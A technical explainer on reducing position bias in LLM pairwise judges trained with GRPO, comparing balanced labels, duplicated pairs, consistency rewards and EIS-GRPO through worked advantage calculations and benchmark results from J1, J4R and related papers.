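Several judges in the previous comparisons flipped less often after training, even though they were not explicitly rewarded for consistency. Developers who want to reduce flips deliberately usually start with one of three simple remedies: balancing how often each letter is correct, showing every pair in both orders, or rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders.

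### Balanced labels and duplicated pairs

The developer balances the labels by putting the better response in slot A for half the training pairs and in slot B for the other half. Each pair still appears only once.

An unbalanced training set, in which the correct answer is more often in one position, rewards the judge for favoring that position. Suppose a judge cannot tell which response is better and answers A in six of eight rollouts for every pair. GRPO gives each A verdict an advantage of +0.577 when A is correct and −0.577 when B is correct. If A is correct in 70% of the pairs, A verdicts receive positive advantages more often than negative ones, and the judge learns to answer A even more often.

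To duplicate the pairs, the developer includes each one in both orders, changing the correct letter to match. This balances the correct letters within every part of the data as well as overall. A set with equal numbers of As and Bs might still have A correct in most of its mathematics pairs and B in most of its chat pairs, and a judge could learn to pick a letter by subject. Duplication prevents this, and it also stops the judge from gaining reward by memorising the letter that goes with a familiar pair. However, it doubles the size of the training set, which is why, according to Xu and colleagues, developers with a lot of data tend to use balanced labels instead.

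Both methods stop training from creating a preference for a slot, but they do little to remove one that already exists. In the example above, the judge answers A in six of eight rollouts in both orders. Its A verdicts get +0.577 in one order and −0.577 in the other, and its B verdicts get −1.732 and +1.732, so the effects on each letter cancel exactly. A judge that always answers A is correct in exactly one of the two orders, so on pairs it can't evaluate, it gets the same average reward as it would by tossing a coin.

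A judge trained on balanced labels can still favor one answer position. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge for answers that combine text and images. Before they added a reward for consistency, the judge chose answer A about twice as often as answer B, although each was correct equally often.

The accuracy reward discourages position bias on pairs where the judge favors the better response. Suppose a judge's odds of choosing the better response are 9 to 1 when that response comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. The judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, or 70% on average. Without the bias, its odds would be 3 to 1 in both orders and it would be right 75% of the time, so the reward encourages removing the bias. But if the judge favors the worse response by the same odds, the bias raises its accuracy from 25% to 30%, and the reward encourages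 keeping it.

Duplication has a stronger effect in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), at least for judges that write only a letter. SFT makes the correct letter more probable even if the model would never have written it, and it pushes harder when that letter was less probable. On pairs that the judge cannot evaluate, the pushes toward A and B balance only when the two letters are equally likely. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge of short stories this way, turning 21,000 pairs into 42,000 examples.

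### A judge that always answers "A"

GRPO can only reinforce verdicts that the judge produces, so duplicating the pairs in both orders does not help a judge that always answers A. Each order has its own group of eight rollouts, and the judge's rewards are all 1 in one group and all 0 in the other, so every advantage is still zero. Xu and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a missing link, because duplication puts both orders in the data but the model treats each as an unrelated example.

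An occasional B restores the training signal. If one of the eight rollouts answers B when B is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.646 and the other seven get −0.378 each. But if the judge also answers B once in eight rollouts when A is correct, that rollout gets −2.646, and the pushes toward A and B cancel across the two cases, as before. Training makes progress only if the judge answers B more often when B is correct than when A is.

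Training then reinforces the reasoning that led to the correct verdict. In the AIME problem, rollouts that test b = 49 will find that the answer 70 is correct, whichever slot it occupies. They earn the reward by answering B in one order and A in the other, so the model becomes more likely to test the missing base without coming to favour either letter. Rollouts that answer B at random earn the reward in only one of the two orders.

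The signal appears more often in larger groups. If a judge answers B in 1% of its rollouts, groups with no B contribute nothing, and at least one B appears in only 5% of groups of five, 8% of groups of eight and 15% of groups of 16.

### Paying only when both orders are right

For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues added a reward for consistency. The judge receives 1 if its verdict is correct in both orders of a pair of answers, and 0 otherwise. They compute this reward by processing both orders in the same training batch.

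This reward does distinguish between habits that earn the same under an accuracy reward. The table shows the average reward for three ways of handling pairs that the judge cannot evaluate:

| Habit | Reward per verdict for accuracy | Reward per pair for being right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer response, which is better half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

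The reward is designed to make always answering A the worst strategy for a judge that can't tell which answer is better, and it does. Guessing at random earns more, and following an arbitrary rule about content earns the most. For example, a judge that can't find the error in a proof can double its reward by preferring the longer proof instead of guessing, without learning anything about proofs. The reward therefore favors judging on substance when the judge can do so, and otherwise favors any rule that picks the same answer in both orders.

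Rewarding agreement between orders also doesn't help a judge that always answers A. The judge gets one of the two orders wrong in every pair, so all rollouts in both orders earn 0 and every advantage is zero. As with the accuracy reward, the judge must occasionally answer B before it can learn.

The result then depends on how the trainer matches the rollouts. Each pair has several rollouts in each order, five in J1's case. The trainer could apply "correct in both orders" by comparing the first rollout in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, by taking a majority vote in each order, or by requiring every rollout to be right. Whitehouse and colleagues do not state which they did, or whether a GRPO group contained one order or both. They built J1 on verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, but their paper does not link to the code for the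 reward.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a judge answers A in four of five rollouts in each order, and the trainer matches rollouts by number, with a separate group for each order:

| Rollout | Better response first | Better response second | Advantages for accuracy (first order, second order) | Reward for both | Advantage in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, right | A, wrong | +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
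| 2 | A, right | A, wrong | +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | A, right | A, wrong | +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | A, right | B, right | +0.5, +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| 5 | B, wrong | A, wrong | −2.0, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the accuracy reward, the advantages of the A verdicts add up to zero, and so do those of the B verdicts. With the joint reward, the A verdicts add up to −1.5 and the B verdicts to +1.5. Matching by number therefore pushes the judge away from the slot it picks more often, even on a pair it can't evaluate.

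The method is noisy, however. In the first order, rollouts 1 to 4 give the same correct verdict, but only rollout 4 gains from it, because its partner happened to be right. If the single correct B had been in row 5 instead, no row would have had two correct verdicts, and the model would have learned nothing from the pair.

If the joint reward instead depends on the majority verdict in each order, all ten rollouts in this example would earn 0, because most verdicts in the second order are wrong. The accuracy reward would have reinforced the one correct B, but this joint reward would not. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge flipped on fewer pairs with the consistency reward than without it, which suggests that their version changed the updates in some useful way, though this result doesn't show how they matched the rollouts.

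### How an agreement bonus cancels

A developer can also keep the accuracy reward and add a bonus for agreement between orders. Raychev and colleagues did this when they trained judges of creative writing with GRPO. For each order, they sampled eight rollouts and took a majority vote. If both majorities were correct, each correct rollout received a reward of 2 instead of 1. Incorrect rollouts always received 0.

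This looks like a strong incentive, since it doubles the reward for being right in both orders. But Raychev and colleagues showed that it has practically no effect on training. Take a group in which six of eight rollouts are correct:

| | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
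| With the bonus | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.866 | +0.577 | −1.732 |

Doubling the rewards doubles the distance of each reward from the mean, but it also doubles the standard deviation by which GRPO divides that distance. In general, let aᵢ be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, with mean ā and standard deviation s. If the bonus multiplies every correct reward in the group by c, then

(c·aᵢ − c·ā) / (c·s) = (aᵢ − ā) / s

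and c disappears. In practice, programs add a tiny constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus has the same effect as shrinking ε to ε/c, which is negligible.

The bonus cancels completely whatever its size. With a bonus of 100, the average reward would still rise steeply as the judge became more consistent, and a developer who saw this rise could easily conclude that the bonus was working.

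The judges did improve. One with 4 billion parameters went from 60.0% to 83.2% agreement with the reference labels. Raychev and colleagues explicitly attribute none of the improvement to the bonus.

### When the bonus survives

A bonus can affect training if it gives different rewards to correct rollouts in the same group. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this by pairing rollouts from the two orders by number. The i-th rollout in one order and the i-th in the other both receive +1 if they pick the same response and −1 if they do not. The method multiplies this bonus by a weight λ and adds it to a reward of +1 for a correct verdict or −1 for a wrong one. Two correct rollouts in the same group can then earn different amounts if only one agrees with its partner.

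Their bonus also pays for agreement on the wrong response. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, two matched rollouts earn these totals:

- Both right: 2 + 2λ
- One right and one wrong: −2λ
- Both wrong: −2 + 2λ

If λ is greater than 0.5, the judge receives more reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. A smaller λ still narrows the difference. The joint reward in J1 avoids this because two wrong verdicts get no reward. For multiple-choice questions, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues reward agreement with the group's most common choice, which may also be wrong.

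Kumar and colleagues test each rollout separately for agreement between orders. Their judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks the claims against its descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the answers. The trainer swaps the two answers, swaps the labels in the judge's notes to match, deletes the evaluation and scores, and has the judge write them again at temperature zero. The rollout earns a bonus of 1 if the same answer still wins.

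This takes less compute than a complete second judgement, but it tests less because the judge keeps its notes from the original order. The bonus therefore does not measure whether the judge would have examined the answers differently in the other order. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle learn to write coherent notes unrelated to the images and still produce a verdict that holds after the swap, though they consider this difficult.

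Putting both orders into one group can also preserve the effect of a bonus, but only if the bonus differs between the orders. Raychev and colleagues' bonus doubles the reward of every correct rollout in both orders, so dividing by the combined group's standard deviation would still cancel it. A different rule would keep its effect by adding 1 to a correct rollout's reward only if the majority in the *other* order is right. Suppose a judge is right in all eight rollouts when the better response comes first and in two of eight when it comes second. Each of the eight correct rollouts in the first order then gets a reward of 1, and each of the two in the second order gets 2. In a combined group of 16, the two have an advantage of +1.89 and the eight have +0.38, whereas without the bonus all ten would have +0.77. If each order had its own group, this bonus would cancel too.

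The last possibility is to leave out the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Xu and colleagues mention, subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Kumar and colleagues also only subtract the mean, over a group that combines 32 rollouts with their 32 swapped continuations. Without the division, Raychev and colleagues' bonus would double the advantages for some pairs and leave the others unchanged. The table shows the advantages in the second order, where the better response is in slot B:

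| Correct rollouts out of 8 (first order, second order) | Both majorities right? | Without the bonus (correct, wrong) | With the bonus (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 | Yes | +0.25, −0.75 | +0.50, −1.50 |
| 7, 2 | No | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 |
| 2, 2 | No | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 |

The bonus gives extra weight to pairs that the judge already gets mostly right in both orders. It would help eliminate the remaining errors on those pairs, but it adds nothing for a pair that usually flips, such as the one with seven correct rollouts in one order and two in the other. Because the easy pairs now contribute more to the total update, the flipping pairs have less influence on it.

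Matching rollouts individually and rewarding them only when both verdicts are correct has the opposite effect. On the pair with seven correct rollouts in the strong order and two in the weak order, a correct verdict in the weak order has a seven in eight chance of being matched with another correct verdict and earning the reward, while one in the strong order has only a two in eight chance. Training therefore concentrates on the order in which the judge usually fails.

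## Comparing both orders within one training group

When Xu and colleagues trained J4R, they changed what each rollout is compared with, rather than changing the reward as an agreement bonus does. Plain GRPO compares a judgement only with other judgements of the same pair of answers in the same order. Their variant, equivalent initial state GRPO (EIS-GRPO), also compares it with judgements of that pair in the opposite order.

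### How EIS-GRPO works

The "initial state" is the prompt. Two prompts are equivalent if they differ only in ways that should not matter. For example, the same maths problem might be introduced by "Think step-by-step" in one prompt and "Provide reasoning before answering" in the other. Equivalent prompts are hard to find in a large dataset but easy to make. For a pairwise judge, swapping the order of the two answers produces an equivalent prompt.

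Training on one pair then works like this:

1. Write the prompt in both orders and record the correct letter for each.
2. Sample 16 rollouts from each order, 32 in total.
3. Reward each rollout using the correct letter for its own order.
4. Compute two advantages for each rollout, one against all 32 and one against the 16 from its own order, and add them.
5. Update the model on each rollout, conditioned on the order that produced it.

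For a rollout with reward R, the advantage is

A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

The two parts are a joint term and a within-order term, which Xu and colleagues call the global and the local advantage. According to the paper, the joint term teaches the model that the two orders are equivalent, while the within-order term makes it improve in each. Clipping and the KL penalty work as in plain GRPO. The method takes no more training time than plain GRPO with groups of 32, because it splits the same number of rollouts between the two orders.

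The idea comes from SimCLR, which trains image models to represent altered copies of a picture in similar ways. EIS-GRPO links the two orders only through the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, and it never compares the model's internal representations.

### Why the correct letter must swap

Xu and colleagues illustrate the swap with a multiple-choice question about which animal flies. "Bird" is option C in one version and option A in another, so the correct letter changes while the correct answer stays the same. Rewards can therefore be compared across versions, even though the texts are not interchangeable.

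The same holds for the AIME pair. When the correct answer, 70, is in slot B, a good critique faults Assistant A for missing the base 49 and ends with B. In the opposite order, a good critique faults Assistant B and ends with A. If the trainer made this second critique more likely in response to the first prompt, the judge would learn to prefer the wrong answer, 21. Step 5 therefore keeps each rollout with its own order.

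A similar method for models that read images does move rollouts from one prompt to another. In *NoisyRollout*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a model on geometry problems with 12 rollouts each, six from the original diagram and six from a copy with added visual noise. All 12 form one group for computing the advantage. The update treats every rollout as if the model had written it from the clean diagram. This works because noise does not change the answer to a geometry problem. The model learns from solutions it might not have written given the clean diagram.

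Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2,100 problems, averaged 59.2% on five other benchmarks, compared with 57.2% after plain GRPO and 53.3% before training. The mismatch between rollout and prompt can lower accuracy, so they gradually reduce the noise during training. Without this reduction, accuracy on the geometry test fell from 54.9% to 43.9%.

### Two biased judges

Suppose a judge answers A in 12 of 16 rollouts for each order, and every output is well formatted. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1.5 and a wrong one receives 0.5. The better response is in slot A in order 1 and slot B in order 2, so the judge is right 12 times in order 1 and four times in order 2. Over all 32 rollouts, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

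| | Correct | Within-order term (right, wrong) | Joint term (right, wrong) | Sum (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 12 of 16 | +0.577, −1.732 | +1, −1 | +1.577, −2.732 |
| Order 2 | 4 of 16 | +1.732, −0.577 | +1, −1 | +2.732, −1.577 |

A correct verdict in the order that the judge usually gets wrong has the largest positive advantage, as it already did with the within-order term alone. The joint term reduces the ratio between the advantages of correct verdicts in the two orders from 3 (+1.732 to +0.577) to 1.7 (+2.732 to +1.577).

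The advantages for each letter also still cancel across the two orders. The 12 A verdicts in order 1 have a total advantage of +18.9, and the 12 in order 2 have −18.9. The B verdicts total −10.9 in order 1 and +10.9 in order 2.

The joint term makes a more visible difference for a judge that always answers A. With separate groups, every advantage was zero. In a joint group, the judge has 16 correct and 16 wrong verdicts, so each A verdict gets an advantage of +1 in order 1 and −1 in order 2. This seems to provide the link between the orders that was missing, because the failures in one order are now compared with the successes in the other.

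### What the joint term does on average

On average, however, these advantages do not discourage the habit. This argument applies two general results about reinforcement learning to Xu and colleagues' formula, and they do not make it themselves. It assumes large groups, well-formatted outputs and no clipping.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the judge's probabilities of being right in the two orders. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. A rollout y adds its advantage times ∇log π(y), the direction that makes y more probable, to the model's update.

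Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Shrinking the Variance* that subtracting any number from a rollout's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the number does not depend on that rollout. This is because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all become more probable at once.

The average push from a rollout in order 1 is therefore in the direction of ∇p₁, whether the trainer subtracts the mean of 16 rewards or of 32. (Each mean includes the rollout's own reward, which makes the push smaller by a sixteenth or a thirty-second but does not change its direction.)

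The division by the standard deviation does make a difference. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations within each order, s the standard deviation over both, and m = (p₁ + p₂)/2 the judge's per-order accuracy on the pair. The average pushes are then

within-order terms: ∇p₁/s₁ + ∇p₂/s₂

joint term: ∇p₁/s + ∇p₂/s = 2∇m/s

The joint term rewards accuracy in each order, as an ordinary accuracy reward does, and weights both orders equally. It does not penalize disagreement between the orders. A reward given only when the model is right in both orders would instead raise the product p₁p₂, with an average gradient of p₂∇p₁ + p₁∇p₂. For the judge that answers A three quarters of the time, this gives three times as much weight to the order the judge usually gets wrong.

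Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that when rewards are either right or wrong, the quantity GRPO maximises for each prompt is approximately 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This quantity increases with p, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but the objective still favours a higher probability of a correct answer.

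The same steps give 4 arcsin √m for the joint term. A judge that always answers A and a judge that tosses a coin both have m = 0.5, so the joint term has the same value for both. The within-order terms also have the same sum for both, because arcsin √p + arcsin √(1 − p) = π/2 for every p. So on a pair that the judge cannot evaluate, the full EIS-GRPO objective does not depend on how strongly the judge favours a slot.

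This also explains the +1 in order 1 and the −1 in order 2 for the judge that always answers A. In order 1, the update makes the 16 sampled critiques more likely and other critiques that would also have ended in A less likely. In order 2, it does the reverse. If the judge occasionally answers B, the −1s in order 2 make B slightly more likely, and the +1s in order 1 make B less likely by the same amount.

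Small groups change the weights, but within each order the average update still favours correct verdicts. This is because, given the other 31 results, a rollout has one fixed advantage if it is right and a lower one if it is wrong. Davis and Recht use this argument for ordinary groups, and it also works for joint ones.

The joint term does change how much different pairs count. The weight on a pair is the gap between the advantages of a right and a wrong verdict in the same order:

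| Correct out of 16 (order 1, order 2) | Gap, within-order term | Gap, joint term | Gap, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 8.26 |
| 15, 1 | 4.13 | 2.00 | 6.13 |
| 12, 12 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.62 |
| 12, 4 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 4.31 |
| 8, 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Plain GRPO gives equal weight to a pair of answers with 15 correct rollouts in each order and a pair with 15 in one order and one in the other. EIS-GRPO gives about a quarter less weight to the second pair, on which the judge's verdict nearly always changes when the answers are swapped. In this respect, its weighting favours pairs on which the judge is already consistent.

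### The joint term alone

When Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B with the joint term but without the within-order term, its results barely changed. On JudgeBench, it still judged 49.1% of pairs correctly in both orders, and its consistency rose from 68.9% to 69.4%. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 37.7% to 38.0%, and its consistency stayed at 68.6%.

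This is worse than the calculation predicts, since the model should learn roughly as much from the joint term alone as from plain GRPO on both orders. The within-order term alone is nearly the same as plain GRPO on duplicated pairs in groups of 16, which reached 51.1% on *JudgeBench*. Using both terms together reached 56.9%.

To explain the failure, Xu and colleagues imagine a strong order with 12 rewards of 1.5 and four of 1.0, and a weak order with four rewards of 1.0 and 12 of 0.0. The four best rollouts in the weak order deserve strong encouragement, but the joint term gives them little because 1.0 is only slightly above the mean of all 32 rewards. Xu and colleagues list the joint advantage for these rollouts as 1.732, which is large and would contradict this argument. Their formula gives 0.285, and they use that value in their total of 2.017 for the two terms.

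A larger problem with the example is that their reward scheme produces only 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, never 1.0 or 0.0. If the outputs are well formatted, a correct verdict in the weak order earns 1.5, the highest reward in the group. In the earlier example, such a verdict gets +1 from the joint term, compared with +1.732 from the within-order term. But the joint term also penalizes wrong verdicts in that order more, so the gap between right and wrong verdicts falls only from 2.31 to 2.00.

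More of the useful signal is lost on strongly biased pairs. With 15 correct rollouts in one order and one in the other, the joint term halves the gap, while the overall size of the advantages stays the same. The useful signal is therefore half as strong, with the same amount of noise. This could slow training, but it hardly explains a judge that learns nothing.

Two other groups tried something similar. Before settling on their final design, Liu and colleagues updated the model on each rollout using the image it was generated from, clean or noisy, much as EIS-GRPO uses the order each rollout was generated from. They found no meaningful improvement over plain GRPO and suggest that the method had become ordinary data augmentation, or extra training on altered copies. This is only weak evidence about the joint term, because they give no figures, tried few settings and do not specify whether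 clean and noisy images still shared one advantage.

The most detailed comparison comes from the permutation-aware GRPO of Zheng and colleagues, which also computes one advantage over both orders and has no within-order term. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with eight rollouts per order and tested the joint advantage and their reward for agreement separately. The figures are averages of three training runs:

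| Training | JudgeBench, both orders correct | JudgeBench, consistency | MT-Bench, both orders correct | MT-Bench, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 34.8% | 22.2% | 25.2% |
| Plain GRPO, both orders | 28.2% | 56.1% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| With the agreement reward | 29.2% | 56.5% | 66.5% | 83.1% |
| With the joint advantage | 30.5% | 55.4% | 67.8% | 84.2% |
| With both | 32.4% | 58.3% | 71.7% | 88.0% |

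Here the joint advantage worked at least as well as plain GRPO, even without a within-order term, so the failure Xu and colleagues found does not always occur. On JudgeBench, the joint advantage slightly raised consistent accuracy but not consistency, as expected of a term that does not reward agreement. On MT-Bench, it raised consistency by 3.6 points, more than the agreement reward did. The calculation does not predict this larger gain, although reweighting or lower noise could cause it. Only the combination clearly raised consistency on both tests.

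These figures warrant some caution because the full method's reported per-order accuracy on *JudgeBench*, 57.1%, is higher than the 53.3% maximum that its consistent accuracy and consistency would allow if all three figures covered the same outputs.

### What could explain the gain

If the joint term does not reward agreement, it is unclear why adding it to the within-order term raised accuracy and consistency so much. Chance is one of several possible explanations. Xu and colleagues report a single result for each variant, and when J1 was trained with different rewards, scores on small tests moved by several points even where the training signal should have been practically the same.

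Changing the weighting could improve the judge, but it is not clear that this would reduce flips, because EIS-GRPO gives flipping pairs relatively less weight. Adding two terms also roughly doubles the advantages, which makes each update larger unless the optimiser rescales it, as Adam and other common optimisers largely do.

Comparing both orders in one group might also help by reducing noise. Zeng and colleagues show that the mean of a few rollouts is a poor estimate of a prompt's expected reward, and that mixing in the mean of other prompts can make training steadier. Their formula for the weight of this shared mean depends on how similar the prompts are. If the judge is equally accurate in both orders, the shared mean gets all the weight, but for the pair with 12 and four correct rollouts it gets only 9%. EIS-GRPO's sum is equivalent to a weight of 46%, so on flipping pairs it gives the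 shared mean much more weight than would minimise the noise.

If noise were the main problem, larger groups should help steadily. Xu and colleagues varied the total number of rollouts per pair and tested the judges on ReasoningJudgeBench. The last column follows from the other two if every output contained a readable verdict:

| Rollouts per pair | Both orders correct | Consistency | Per-order accuracy |
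|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.9% | 74.9% | 53.5% |
| 24 | 40.7% | 72.5% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| 64 | 44.7% | 80.0% | 54.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that performance increases with group size and that the method needs enough rollouts for a strong contrast between the orders. But the whole gain in consistent accuracy comes between 24 and 32 rollouts, a step that reduces the random error of the group mean by only 13%. Going from 16 to 24 reduces it by 18% and going from 32 to 64 by 29%, yet neither step raised the score. The jump could reflect a threshold near 32 rollouts or a difference between individual training runs. Most of it comes from fewer flips, since per-order accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Larger groups take longer to generate, but they need no extra graphics memory because the model processes the updates in sequence.

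Clipping could matter because a constant shift in the advantages cancels only if every token counts in full. When clipping removes some tokens, a shared mean can change the direction of the average update. The effect is probably small here. Xu and colleagues used a rollout batch of 256 and a training batch of 128, which suggests two updates per batch of rollouts. Clipping removes nothing in the first update because the model has not yet changed.

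Critique length has a similar side effect. EIS-GRPO, like the original GRPO, divides each rollout's contribution by its length. When both orders share a mean, this slightly favours shorter critiques in the order the judge mostly gets right and longer ones in the other. Critiques grew by nearly 50% during J4R's training, but the paper does not report their length by order.

Xu and colleagues mention more varied rollouts as an advantage, citing *NoisyRollout*, where noisy images made the solutions more varied early in training. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increased variety similarly, but it raised plain GRPO's average score only from 56.2% to 56.7%, compared with 58.5% for the noisy images. Variety alone therefore does not explain *NoisyRollout*'s gain. It is an even weaker explanation for EIS-GRPO, where the model learns to judge each order only from that order's rollouts,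 and training on duplicated pairs provides the same variety.

Finally, EIS-GRPO always processes the two orders together. In a shuffled set of duplicated pairs, they may be many updates apart, so the model may move towards A and then back towards B much later. Processing both at once lets these opposing changes cancel immediately, which could make training steadier even without a joint advantage.

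A few additional training runs, each repeated with several random seeds, could separate these explanations:

| Training run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Within-order term only, doubled, with both orders in the same update | Whether the joint term adds anything beyond larger updates and processing the orders together |
| The same, rescaled to EIS-GRPO's gap between right and wrong verdicts | Whether the weighting alone produces the gain |
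| Shared or separate means that leave out the rollout's own reward, with no division by the standard deviation | Whether a shared mean helps by changing the noise, since the average push is then identical |
| EIS-GRPO with the joint term computed from the opposite order of a different pair | Whether it matters that both orders show the same two answers |
| EIS-GRPO with one update per batch of rollouts | Whether clipping plays a part |

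## What training against position bias gained

Xu and colleagues compared EIS-GRPO with plain GRPO on balanced and on duplicated data. Every run started from CompassJudger-7B and used the same 10,000 pairs. They ran GRPO on the duplicated data twice, once with 16 rollouts per prompt and once with 32. The 16-rollout run is the closest comparison because it takes as long as EIS-GRPO and makes the same number of updates. The 32-rollout run takes twice as long.

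| Training | JudgeBench, both orders correct | JudgeBench, consistency | JudgeBench, per-order accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders correct | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, per-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| Balanced data, 32 rollouts | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| Duplicated data, 16 rollouts | 51.1% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 38.8% | 71.6% | 53.0% |
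| Duplicated data, 32 rollouts | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

As in the earlier tables, per-order accuracy follows from the other two measures.

EIS-GRPO has the highest score in every column. In consistent accuracy on *JudgeBench*, it leads balanced data by 4.9 percentage points and duplicated data by 5.7. Xu and colleagues report these leads as relative gains of 9.4% and 11.2%.

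### Agreement and accuracy

Per-order accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, so consistent accuracy can rise because the judge gets more single verdicts right or because it flips less often. On *JudgeBench*, EIS-GRPO raised consistent accuracy by 7.7 points, of which 1.6 came from per-order accuracy and 6.1 from fewer flips. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it raised consistent accuracy by 7.3 points, of which only 1.4 came from per-order accuracy. With duplicated data, per-order accuracy fell slightly on both tests, so the whole gain came from fewer flips.

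Of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, the starting judge was right in both orders on 172, wrong in both on 69, and flipped on 109. After EIS-GRPO, it was right in both orders on 199, wrong in both on 85, and flipped on 66. It flipped on 43 fewer pairs, but while 27 more were right in both orders, 16 more were wrong in both. The share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3% on JudgeBench and from 30.9% to 35.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

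After training, the judge more often gives the same verdict when the answers are swapped, but these consistent verdicts are about as likely to be right as before. On JudgeBench, 71% of them were right before training and 70% after. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the figures were 55% and 56%.

The small rise in per-order accuracy does not necessarily mean that the judge became better at finding errors. If a judge already tends to prefer the better response, reducing its position bias is enough to raise per-order accuracy. The rise is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives slightly different consistency figures for ReasoningJudgeBench, which reduce the rise from 1.4 points to 0.4.

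The evidence for better judgement is stronger for the version of J4R trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its per-order accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 51.3%, barely above chance, to 54.8%, about the same as the version trained from CompassJudger. The CompassJudger version scores higher on consistent accuracy because it changes its verdict less often when the order of the answers is swapped.

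### Which differences exceed the sampling error

The standard error of a score is about half its margin of error. For a score near 50%, it is 2.7 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 1.3 points on ReasoningJudgeBench's 1,483. If two scores vary independently, the difference between them has a larger standard error, about 3.8 points on JudgeBench and 1.8 on ReasoningJudgeBench. A difference of more than twice its standard error is unlikely to come from the choice of pairs alone.

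| EIS-GRPO's lead in consistent accuracy | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Over the starting judge | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Over balanced data | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Over duplicated data, 16 rollouts | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Over duplicated data, 32 rollouts | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Twice the standard error | 7.5 | 3.6 |

EIS-GRPO clearly improved on the starting judge. On JudgeBench, none of its leads over the other training methods exceeds the threshold. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its lead over training on duplicated data with 16 rollouts is well above the threshold, and its lead over training on balanced data is just above it. Its lead over training on duplicated data for twice as long does not exceed the threshold.

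Per-order accuracy rose by 1.6 and 1.4 points on the two tests, less than one standard error of the difference in each case. But on ReasoningJudgeBench, the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose by 4.6 points, well over twice the standard error of that increase.

These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because all the judges saw the same pairs and part of the variation cancels. An exact test would require each judge's verdict on each pair. The thresholds also don't account for chance differences between training runs, which could be just as large.

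The gains also differ by subject. On ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose by 10.8 points in mathematics and 8.9 in multi-hop reasoning, but by only 4.3 in each of the other two splits. The subjects of the training data were mathematics and ReClor's reading comprehension, which makes up almost half of the multi-hop split.

The pattern on *JudgeBench* was different. The judge got 27 more pairs right in both orders, with gains of 15 on knowledge questions, eight on reasoning problems and five on coding problems, and a loss of one on mathematics. (The paper's coding score repeats the overall score, apparently by mistake, so the coding figure here was calculated from the total.) Training on MATH and ReClor is unlikely to have taught the judge many facts for university-level knowledge questions, so much of the gain on those questions probably came from fewer flips.

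### J1's consistency reward

Whitehouse and colleagues ran a larger test of the same question. They trained three 8-billion-parameter pairwise versions of J1: one on each pair in a single random order, one on both orders, and one with a reward for being right in both. They report accuracy in each order directly, and the per-order figures below are averages of the two. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs, so twice the standard error of a difference in consistent accuracy is about 1.2 points.

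| Judge | PPE Correctness, per-order accuracy | PPE Correctness, both orders correct | PPE Correctness, flips | JudgeBench, per-order accuracy | JudgeBench, both orders correct | JudgeBench, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| J1, single order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| J1, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
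| J1, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

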